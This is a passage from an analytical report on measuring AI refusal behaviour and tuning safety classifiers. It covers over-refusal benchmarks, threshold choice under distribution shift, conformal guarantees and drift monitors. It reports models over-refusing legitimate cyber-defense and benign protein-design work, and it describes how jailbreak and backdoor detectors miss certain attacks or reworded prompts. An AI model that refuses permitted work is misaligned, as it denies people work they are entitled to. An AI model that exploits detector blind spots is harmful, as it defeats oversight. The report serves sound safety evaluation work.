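In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas compared 21 models whose parameters anyone can download. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. The table gives OR-Bench results for five of the models. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
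|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, although their detailed results list Mistral-7B at 0.04%. Across the models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was about −0.03, so neither rate helps to predict the other.

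That correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which refused far more harmless prompts than any other and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Without it, the correlation in the detailed results is about −0.38, so models that over-refuse more tend to be somewhat safer, though with so few models this could be chance. When Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on OR-Bench, those that blocked more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones. The audit is therefore weak evidence that the two rates are unrelated. It does show that a model can refuse a great deal and still be unsafe, like Airavata, or do well on both measures, like Qwen-2.5-7B.

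This is consistent with the trade-off a developer faces when moving a threshold, because that trade-off holds within one classifier or model, while an audit compares models of different quality. Suppose a weak model has a discriminability, d′, of 2, a strong one has a d′ of 4, and each developer can choose a loose or a strict threshold.

| Model | Loose: harmless refused / harmful missed | Strict: harmless refused / harmful missed |
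|---|---|---|
| Weak (d′ = 2) | 2% / 52% | 20% / 12% |
| Strong (d′ = 4) | 2% / 2.6% | 20% / 0.08% |

Either developer can cut misses by accepting more wrongful refusals. But if the weak model is strict and the strong one is loose, an auditor will find that the model with ten times as many wrongful refusals also misses more harmful requests. If the weak model were loose and the strong one strict, the auditor would find that the model with more wrongful refusals misses fewer. The correlation across models depends on which thresholds their developers chose, so it can't be used to predict how many wrongful refusals a developer would add by tightening its own.

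Experiments on a single model do show this over-refusal. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several defenses against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A defense called RB cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B to 5.46%, but the model refused 75.96% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

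### Defenders who sound like attackers

A single over-refusal rate also hides differences between tasks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 legitimate prompts that students wrote during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. Refusal rates for the three models combined varied much more between tasks than the overall rates did between models.

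| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The overall rate was 12.2%, but a student reading logs and a student hardening a server would each face a different rate. These rates may be somewhat high, because Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic advice as a refusal and detected it with a program that looks for telltale phrases.

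Vocabulary partly explains the refusals. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. But the researchers also trained programs to predict refusals, and one that used only the presence of such words or a claim of authorization scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. So students could not have avoided most refusals by dropping a few words. The result also fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that models treat harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes as closely related.

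The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which a student indicated that the work was authorized, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. Students may have mentioned their role mainly when they were asking for something risky, so the researchers also rewrote refused prompts to remove the statement. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statement itself increased refusals, although part of the drop could be due to chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

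They also report that the models refused half of the prompts that had both an authorization claim and attack vocabulary. The other percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts, so this figure deserves little weight.

The competition data contain no requests from attackers, so they can't show whether refusing did any good. A 34.3% refusal rate on malware analysis might be tolerable if the same models refused nearly every attacker, but it would be pointless if they refused only a third. Tests on offensive tasks suggest that models are far from reliable at refusing them. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports results for eight models on 20 offensive challenges. The models ran as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks on their own. Six of them refused 5% of the time or less, and Claude Opus 4.5 never refused. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, but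 only 13 of its refusals came after it had identified the target as a live production system. Developers can therefore make both errors in the same field, blocking people who defend systems and letting agents attack them.

### Biology prompts at graded risk

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the task from the effect of its danger. It contains 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design, and only the protein changes within each set. One set asks for a new protein that will bind tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates in the dual-use version. The researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026.

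They also wrote 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse. These prompts ask for help making something more harmful and have no medical or defensive purpose. The table shows refusal rates for eight of the models. Its last column is Youden's J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Should refuse | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 |
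| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts overall, 94.6%, but it refused work on ordinary human proteins almost as often as work on regulated toxins. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by overall refusals but separated the two kinds of prompt best. Weidener and colleagues therefore say that treating the refusal rate as a sign of safety misranks models, because the rate combines refusals that protect someone with refusals that only obstruct harmless work.

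Their own measure has a similar weakness, because its ranking depends on which refusals count as correct. A protein that binds a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so a scientist could reasonably argue that a model should answer the dual-use prompts. Scoring models on the 15 clearly harmful prompts instead raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's J from 0.132 to 0.922, close to Grok's 0.970, because Gemini answers most research questions and refuses the requests that nearly everyone would want it to refuse.

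J also gives the two error rates equal weight, regardless of the base rate and how much damage each error does. If we assume that the dual-use prompts are harmful, Grok misses 18.3% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 3.0% of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 misses none and wrongly refuses 33.3%. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the average rule favors Opus once a miss is more than about 160 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a miss must be about 16,600 times as bad. Some developers believe that missing the worst biological misuse would be even worse than that, so Grok's higher J would not be enough reason for them to prefer it.

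No choice of weights makes the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 an improvement on this test. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7 refused all the prompts that Opus 4.6 did and 23 more, 21 of them benign. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration. The stricter safeguard might also stop attackers who disguise what they want, but the researchers used only plainly worded prompts and didn't test attacks, so their results neither support this possibility nor rule it out.

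The refusals probably came mostly from a filter around the Claude models rather than the models' own judgment. Judges attributed 99.8% of them to safety policy, and on the 15 harmful prompts every refusal by a Claude model came back as a filtering notice. The test therefore measured Anthropic's models and filter together, which is also what customers experience. In a smaller experiment, two Claude models still refused all borderline and dual-use prompts when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work.

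Even among benign prompts, refusal rates varied widely by task. The four Claude models in the test refused 10.1% of requests to predict a human protein's structure, 33.9% of requests to design a protein that binds to one and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. They also refused every request to make a protein more stable, though there were only three such prompts. The same setting therefore blocks a biologist who designs enzymes far more often than one who predicts structures, although neither is working on anything dangerous.

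### Results from newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. The three models that Campbell and colleagues used date from 2024, and some in the 21-model audit are older. By August 2026, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had succeeded Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 had succeeded GPT-5.5. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since then.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. The classic over-refusal collections were close to saturated, in that current models answer nearly all of their harmless prompts and scores barely differ between models. Jordan also counted blocks by a provider's classifier separately from refusals by the model. Developers have good reason to do the same, because retraining the model would reduce only the refusals.

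Newer collections divide their subjects more finely. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) present 542 biology prompts by 15 experts with doctorates. They think a model should always answer 144 of these and should refuse another 249, on topics such as obtaining dangerous live pathogens, for all general users. The remaining 149 concern research with both legitimate and harmful uses, and they think a model should answer these only for verified scientists. On that view, refusing one of these 149 prompts is an over-refusal only if the user is a verified scientist. A single over-refusal rate for a product therefore depends on an assumption about who is asking.

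### The same request in different words

A developer can also check whether a model refuses consistently. If a safeguard blocks one wording of a question but allows another, honest users may give up, and the safeguard provides little protection against persistent attackers, who can reword the question.

Some of this inconsistency appears even when the wording stays the same. When a model had refused prompts outside the harmful group, Jordan repeated each one four times. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 of these prompts got at least one refusal and at least one answer. Responses also depend on the earlier conversation. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and several from OpenAI, were given 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests. They complied fully 75% of the time when the request came on its own, 58% when it followed a refusal and 81%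 when it followed an answer. An over-refusal rate measured on isolated prompts may therefore be too low for people who have already been refused once in the same conversation.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied changes of wording directly in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They took 2,000 harmless prompts from existing collections and generated five paraphrases of each, for instance by making the wording more formal or softening an alarming word. They kept those that an automatic measure rated close enough in meaning, which left about 10,000 prompts. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had answered. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and its neighbors, using the individual words, the model's predictions and its uncertainty.

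Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but their scores on this "confusion" measure differed widely. 40.88% of Mistral's refusals were above the researchers' cutoff for severe confusion, compared with 0.40% of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that one model can refuse as often as another but much more consistently.

The size of this contrast depends a lot on the cutoff. Mistral's average score was 0.737 and Qwen's was 0.670, a difference of about 10%, and the cutoff of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average but well above Qwen's. The confusion rate also isn't the share of paraphrases that flip a decision, because the nearest answered prompts don't have to be paraphrases of the refused one and the test for similar meaning was fairly loose. The study is better evidence that models do accept one wording and reject a similar one than of how often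 this happens to users.

### A method that separates look-alikes

Inconsistency and over-refusal would both shrink if a model could better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Lu and colleagues tested a way to teach this before the model learns to refuse anything. Their method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), has two stages:

1. Take 250 harmless look-alike prompts and 500 harmful ones. Adjust the first half or so of the network so that its internal representations of the two kinds move apart, with the strongest push for the pairs that are hardest to separate. Keep the later layers fixed.
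2. Train the model as usual on ordinary examples and on harmful prompts paired with refusals.

If the first stage makes the model treat look-alikes as less similar to harmful prompts, the refusals it learns in the second stage should spread less to the look-alikes.

The table compares DCR with the second stage alone. "Safe replies" is the share of 938 harmful prompts that received a safe response. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions with DCR over its answers without it. A value of 50% would mean no difference.

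| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered: without / with DCR | Safe replies: without / with DCR | DCR answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% / 83% | 72% / 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% / 71% | 95% / 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% / 85% | 93% / 91% | 46.0% |

On the two larger models, over-refusal fell by more than half, while safety fell by one or two percentage points. Loosening a threshold could also have reduced over-refusal, but it would normally have reduced safety much more. If we count every safe reply as a refusal, d′ for Qwen2.5-7B rises from about 1.2 to 2.1, so the model became better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The quality of ordinary answers fell modestly.

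A reduction in over-refusal can hide a loss of safety. SCANS, a competing method that shifts a model's internal activity while it answers, got Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer 87% of the OR-Bench prompts, more than DCR did. But it also reduced the share of safe replies to 65%.

The look-alike prompts for DCR's first stage came from XSTest, so its high scores on that collection (93% to 98% answered) partly reflect what it had already seen. The OR-Bench results are more informative. Lu and colleagues used small models and fixed sets of harmful prompts, and DCR might do less well against attackers who phrase harmful requests to resemble harmless ones.

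### From refusal rates to losses

A developer can't put these rates directly into a loss formula, because researchers choose test prompts that are hard to classify. The ranking of two models can also depend on the collection of prompts. Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but only 1.56% on XSTest, while Teuken, a European model, refused 4.62% on OR-Bench and 11.11% on XSTest. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that models with various added defenses consistently over-refused more on XSTest than on prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of requests that volunteers wrote for a chatbot.

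Refusal rates for separate tasks are more useful, because a developer can combine them with the product's own task mix, which the developer can learn only from live traffic. If system hardening made up 1% of traffic and a model refused 43.8% of those requests, those refusals would add only 0.44 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. The task would therefore have little effect on the choice of setting under the average rule, unless each refusal did serious harm, but it could determine the choice under the worst-case rule.

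The rates also depend on the judge, more so for harmful compliance than for over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had a second model relabel all the answers, and the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99. For harmful compliance the correlation was only 0.36, and the second judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate ten times as high as the first had. Judges can recognize a refusal fairly easily, but they often disagree about whether a hedged or partial answer did harm. Estimates of how much safety a developer gives up by reducing over-refusal are therefore less reliable than estimates of the reduction itself.

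Judges can also fail outright. In the follow-up experiment on system prompts, Weidener and colleagues found that one judge had given the label "unresponsive" to 58.1% of the answers it assessed, including long technical ones, and they had to change how they counted refusals.

Partial answers are hard to interpret. In the main RefusalBench test, models refused 30.2% of the time and gave answers that left out something substantial another 15.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such partial answers to 64.3% of dual-use prompts. Some of these may have been what a careful expert would write, and others may have omitted the one step a researcher needed, but both count equally toward the rate.

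A count of refusals also doesn't show how much each one matters. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military questions, found that even the model with the most refusals declined only 1.7% of the questions. But the refusals tended to fall on high-stakes subjects, such as the treatment of detainees or when the rules permit an attack, so a count would understate the loss. A count would overstate the loss in a security test described in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), where an agent that refuses at one point can still earn full marks if a later attempt succeeds.

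Refusals are also more disruptive when a model works through many steps without a person present. A student who meets a refusal can reword the question or look up the answer. Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated research pipeline, a refusal at any step can end the run. If every refusal does so, a model that wrongly refuses 5% of steps at random will complete a ten-step task only about 60% of the time.

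## Tests of fixed thresholds on changed traffic

A developer sets a threshold on one sample of requests and then applies it to later ones. The later requests come to differ from the sample as users change, products gain features, and the developer replaces the model. Statisticians call this difference a distribution shift. The rules for choosing a setting all take the error rates on each task as given, so if those rates change, the chosen setting may no longer be a good one.

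### Three kinds of shift

A change in the task mix can change a filter's overall false-positive rate, even if the filter and the requests within each task stay the same. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless coding requests, 1% of harmless general biology requests and 10% of harmless virology requests. If these tasks make up 90%, 9% and 1% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is 0.28%. If virology grows to 5% and coding falls to 86%, the overall rate rises to 0.68%.

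The base rate can also change while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. The false-positive rate and the miss rate then stay the same, but the best threshold changes, and so does the share of blocks that are correct, as in the earlier example of one filter on two tasks.

Finally, the risk of a given request can change. A question about how a common software library writes its log files is routine until someone discovers that attackers can exploit that feature. After that, more of the people who ask are attackers. The wording hasn't changed, so the classifier gives the same scores and the flag rate stays the same, but some of the requests it lets through are now harmful.

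| What changes | Effect at a fixed threshold | Can reweighting repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Overall error rates change, but rates on each task don't | Yes, if the old sample includes every task |
| Base rate | Error rates hold, but the share of correct blocks changes | Yes, if the developer knows the new base rate |
| Meaning of a request | Error rates change, but scores don't | No |

Reweighting counts each old labeled example in proportion to its kind's new share of traffic divided by its old share. In the virology example, each virology request gets a weight of 5 (5% divided by 1%) and each coding request a weight of about 0.96. The developer then looks for the best threshold on the weighted sample. After a change in base rate, the developer weights harmful and harmless examples instead, which has the same effect as Elkan's correction to the odds. A request whose meaning has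 changed is as common as before, so its weight is 1 and its old, wrong label still counts in full. The developer can correct this only with new labels.

### From curated prompts to real conversations

The prompts used to set a threshold often differ from live traffic from the start, because researchers write tidier prompts than users do. *Beyond AUROC* measures the effect on four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity, and on a simpler one that looks for improbable strings of text. The researchers ran each detector on four open models and set every threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then tested the thresholds on 500 prompts from WildChat and 500 from ToxicChat, both collected from real users.

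The earlier false-positive rates, 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% target, came from testing MTK, the detector the researchers studied most closely, on ToxicChat. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Even with a sample of only 200, chance alone would rarely produce a rate above about 9%. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the rate was lower, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number of prompts.

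Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama 2 it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 96.5% to 57.0%. With the earlier, faulty threshold, MTK had flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts on that model.

The remaining protection was very uneven. On Llama 3, MTK caught 95.6% of the attacks from one method of writing jailbreaks and 0.2% of those from another, called SAA. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A small drift in a threshold can therefore determine whether a filter stops all attacks of one type or only a few.

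The researchers also tried to improve detection of the weakest class by adding prompts that resembled SAA attacks to the examples that MTK uses for comparison. On the Vicuna model, this raised detection of SAA attacks from 1.1% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 56.3% to between 42.1% and 49.2%. Group training also improved results for the worst group while lowering the average, and here the drop in the average was large.

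A company's classifiers are probably better than these detectors, but companies also aim for much lower false-positive rates. When the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the twelve kinds. None of the attackers in the study tried to evade the detectors.

### New kinds of work and longer conversations

A detector can work as well on a new task as on the old one but need a different threshold. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) studies a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a secret trigger. Many services save time by having a small model draft the next few tokens (words or parts of words), which the large model then accepts or rejects. When a backdoor activates, the large model rejects more of the drafted tokens, so the detector raises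 an alarm if the acceptance rate is unusually low.

On harmless requests, the average acceptance rate was about 83% for math problems and 68% for summaries. A threshold of 70% might look sensible to a developer who had seen only math problems, but it would probably flag about half of harmless summaries. Within each kind of work, the detector could still tell activated backdoors from normal answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 1.000 on math, 0.979 on chat, 0.965 on code and 0.874 on summaries. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the detector and resetting the threshold on representative traffic. That works well when a product moves from one kind of work to another, but if the product serves all four at once with one threshold, people who want summaries will get most of the false alarms.

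A change of format can have a similar effect. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that decides a case when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. They set the confidence threshold so that the filter decided at least 80% of the cases in a development set, then applied it to three new benchmarks. One contains logs of AI agents at work, and the other two involve judging whether some behavior breaks a given policy. The table shows the share of cases that the filter decided and its F1 score (precision combined with the share of unsafe cases caught, out of 100) on those cases.

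| Benchmark | Ordinary training: decided / F1 | Calibration training: decided / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 34.1% / 87.5 | 73.3% / 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% / 79.9 | 78.4% / 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% / 85.4 | 75.9% / 82.3 |

A developer who had hired enough reviewers for 20% of cases would have needed enough for about 60% or more. Calibration training largely prevented this. It presents the same case in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and an agent's log, and penalizes the filter when its confidence in one format doesn't match how reliably it judges the case in the others. It penalizes overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence. The filter with ordinary training had better F1 scores, mostly because it decided only the easy cases.

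Google DeepMind catches misuse of its Gemini models with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and take little compute to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on requests related to cyberattacks and found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New designs solved this problem, but making probes work across other changes too, such as conversations with many turns, required both a suitable design and varied training data. This evidence deserves extra weight because it informed safeguards that Google deployed.

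A threshold tuned on short chats could be too strict or too loose for someone who pastes in a long report. If a detector reports the highest score it gives to any token, a long harmless text has more chances to trigger a false alarm. With an independent 1 in 100,000 chance per token, a harmless text of 100 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 100,000 tokens 63% of the time. If the detector averages its scores instead, a short harmful passage in a long text barely raises the average. When Wen and colleagues added 200 tokens of harmless text after a backdoored answer, the performance of a detector that averaged over the whole answer fell from 0.97 to 0.54, close to chance. The performance of one that used only the first eight tokens fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

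### Updates of the underlying model

A probe's scores can change when a developer updates the model it reads, even if traffic stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on one version of a public model, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. They made 18 such comparisons across 16 updates.

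The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which went from a raw model to one trained to follow instructions. It at least doubled in two of the other nine, which were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, and fell by more than half in one. The two sets also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

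The largest rise in the false-positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. The change from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction model is more worrying. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The developer might not have noticed, because users would have had fewer wrongful blocks to complain about.

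A common test of classifiers would not have caught any of this. It measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, and in all 18 comparisons the result changed by less than 0.006. If harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 above the new mean and flags 9.2%. The order of the prompts is the same as before, and so is d′.

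Shire and Kim used this formula as an alarm. They scored stored harmless prompts with the old and new models and estimated each model's false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of its scores. Across many layers of the models in the first set, the alarm detected 91.8% of the cases in which the true rate had doubled or halved, and it did not go off in 89.8% of the rest. A check based on the order of the scores detected only 1.9% of the same changes.

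Resetting the threshold using the stored prompts' new scores brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first set. Resetting the threshold this way requires no new labels, because a prompt that was harmless before the update is still harmless. If the users have changed as well as the model, the developer needs recent prompts.

### Recalibration and reweighting

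Recalibration on recent traffic works like this:

1. Draw a sample of recent requests and have people label which are harmless.
2. Score them with the current model and classifier.
3. Move the threshold until the share of harmless requests above it matches the target.
4. Check the error rates on a separate recent sample, task by task.

In the virology example, the overall false-positive rate rose from 0.28% to 0.68% only because more people asked about virology. A developer who resets the threshold to restore the 0.28% rate will loosen the filter for everyone, and will miss more harmful virology requests just as virology becomes more common. It would be better to choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss, or to reapply whatever other rule led to the original choice.

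If the developer knows how the traffic has changed, reweighting can save most of the labeling. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested it on a program that sorts requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. The program acts only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and at least 90% of its actions should be correct. When out-of-scope requests, which fit none of its categories, rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of its actions under the old threshold were correct.

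Exact reweighting using the known share of each kind of request restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the program then acted on only 45.5% of requests. When Priye and colleagues had to estimate the weights, the program acted on 68.7% of requests and was right 86.7% of the time, short of the target.

Part of the drop in performance is unavoidable, because out-of-scope requests are harder and the program has to be more cautious. Another part comes from losing data, because exact reweighting here meant discarding examples until the sample had the right proportions. Raising the out-of-scope share from 6.25% in the original pool to 30% without inventing examples requires discarding about 84% of the in-scope requests, which leaves about a fifth of the sample. This was a sorting task, not a safety filter, but a filter's developer would face the same choice between sending more cases to review and accepting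 more mistakes.

Priye and colleagues also simulated a change of meaning by turning some of the program's confident correct answers into errors. When they changed 5% of these answers, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, and the program acted on 51.7% of requests. When they changed 10%, the procedure could not approve any threshold, as one would expect, since even the most confident answers were then wrong about a tenth of the time.

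### How many examples a rare task needs

A good overall rate can hide a bad one on a rare task, so a careful developer will want to bound the false-positive rate on each task separately. Suppose the filter blocks E out of n harmless virology requests. The developer can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below b if a result this good would be unlikely at a rate of b:

Σᵢ₌₀ᴱ C(n, i) bⁱ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

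where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests from n. If the filter blocks none of them, this reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be about 3/b. For a bound of 0.5%, that is 598 harmless requests without a single wrongful block.

A good filter with a true wrongful-block rate of 0.25% would fail that test about 78% of the time, by blocking at least one of the 598 requests. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 3,900 labeled requests and can tolerate a dozen wrongful blocks. If virology is 1% of traffic, a random sample must contain about 390,000 requests to yield that many, while a task with 90% of traffic would need a sample of only about 4,300. A program that recognizes virology requests can shorten the search, but somebody with the right training must still judge each one, and the sample will lack any requests the program misses.

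Priye and colleagues found the same pattern for their own limit, an error rate of 10%. If the true error rate is 5%, an 80% chance of passing requires 179 examples for one group, or 450 per group for fifty groups whose guarantees must all hold together. If the true rate is 9%, it requires 13,407 for each of the fifty. Being close to the limit therefore increases the number of examples required far more than having many tasks does.

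The easy solution is to merge small groups, but the guarantee may then no longer cover the task that matters. When Priye and colleagues forbade merging across named subject areas, the share of requests their program could handle under a guarantee fell by 17 to 25 percentage points.

### Guarantees for each task

Conformal methods offer a weaker guarantee from fewer examples, whatever shape the scores have. For the false-positive rate on one task, the procedure is:

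1. Score n harmless requests on that task.
2. Set the threshold at the kth highest score.
3. Block a new request only if it scores higher.

If a new harmless request is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, the chance that it gets blocked is at most k/(n + 1). With 199 examples and k = 1, this is 0.5%. The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a bad threshold. This is why 199 examples are enough here, while the stricter test needs at least 598. With fewer than 199, the only way to guarantee 0.5% is to block nothing on that task. Priye and colleagues describe a related method that falls back on a broader group when it can't certify a narrow one.

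Repeating the procedure for every task gives each task its own threshold. If a product can have only one threshold, the developer must set it at or above the highest of these to keep every promise about wrongful blocks. To keep every promise about misses, the developer must also calculate thresholds from labeled harmful requests and set the product's threshold at or below the lowest of them. If that lowest threshold is below the highest one from the harmless requests, no single threshold can meet all the promises, and the developer must give up some of them, build a better classifier or use different thresholds for different tasks.

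All this assumes that new requests resemble the sample. After a shift, developers can try to restore the guarantee by weighting the old examples. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests this with four safety classifiers. For each request, the method outputs a set of possible labels (safe, harmful, both or neither), which should contain the right label 90% of the time. After a shift to paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of sets containing the right label fell from 91% to 39.5% for DeBERTa, a small classifier, and from 89% to 17.5% for the much larger Llama Guard.

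Weighting raised DeBERTa's figure to 78.5% but Llama Guard's by only 1.5 points. To find the weights, a program estimates how typical each old example is of the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the program separated old examples from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight, which has the same effect as no weighting. Leong then reduced the thousands of numbers describing each request to just 32. On a shift to public jailbreak prompts, this raised Llama Guard's figure from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. Leong didn't measure the benefit for other shifts.

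The test was harsh because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful. Weighting is meant to handle changes in what people ask, not in which answers are right, and it might do better after a milder shift. Still, there was no sign of the failure, so a developer who relied on the method would have believed the guarantee had been restored.

### Noticing a shift as it happens

To alert developers to a shift, Leong's monitor compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from normal traffic. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, exceeds a limit. The monitor needs no labels. Leong set the limit by running it on 50 streams without a shift.

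The main experiment had 800 runs, with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor raised an alarm in every run. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came after the shift began and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 requests. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

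Developers should expect worse results in practice, because the traffic in these tests changed abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful. When Leong simulated a small, steady share of shifted requests, the monitor detected the shift 80% of the time only once that share reached 20%. Growth in virology from 1% to 5% of traffic would be far too small for it to detect reliably. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4% after about 930 requests.

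Harmless but varied traffic also set off the monitor. When it came from five sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM gave false alarms on nearly every stream in one run of this experiment and on 6.6% in another, and Leong doesn't claim that it is reliable. Creative writing caused most of the problems. DeBERTa scored 62% of the supposedly harmless creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong had to remove them before the test.

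A monitor that tracks only scores cannot detect that a request's meaning has changed, because the scores stay the same. Detecting the change requires labels and time. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labeled 5% of traffic. When 2.5% of confident correct answers had turned into errors, it raised an alarm within 2,000 observations only 11.3% of the time.

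## What deployed systems show about task mixes and blocking rates

AI companies hold nearly all the records of what people use deployed AI products for and how often safeguards block them. They have published a fair amount about usage, less about blocking rates, and very little that would let an outsider work out the blocking rate for one kind of work.

### What people use chatbots for

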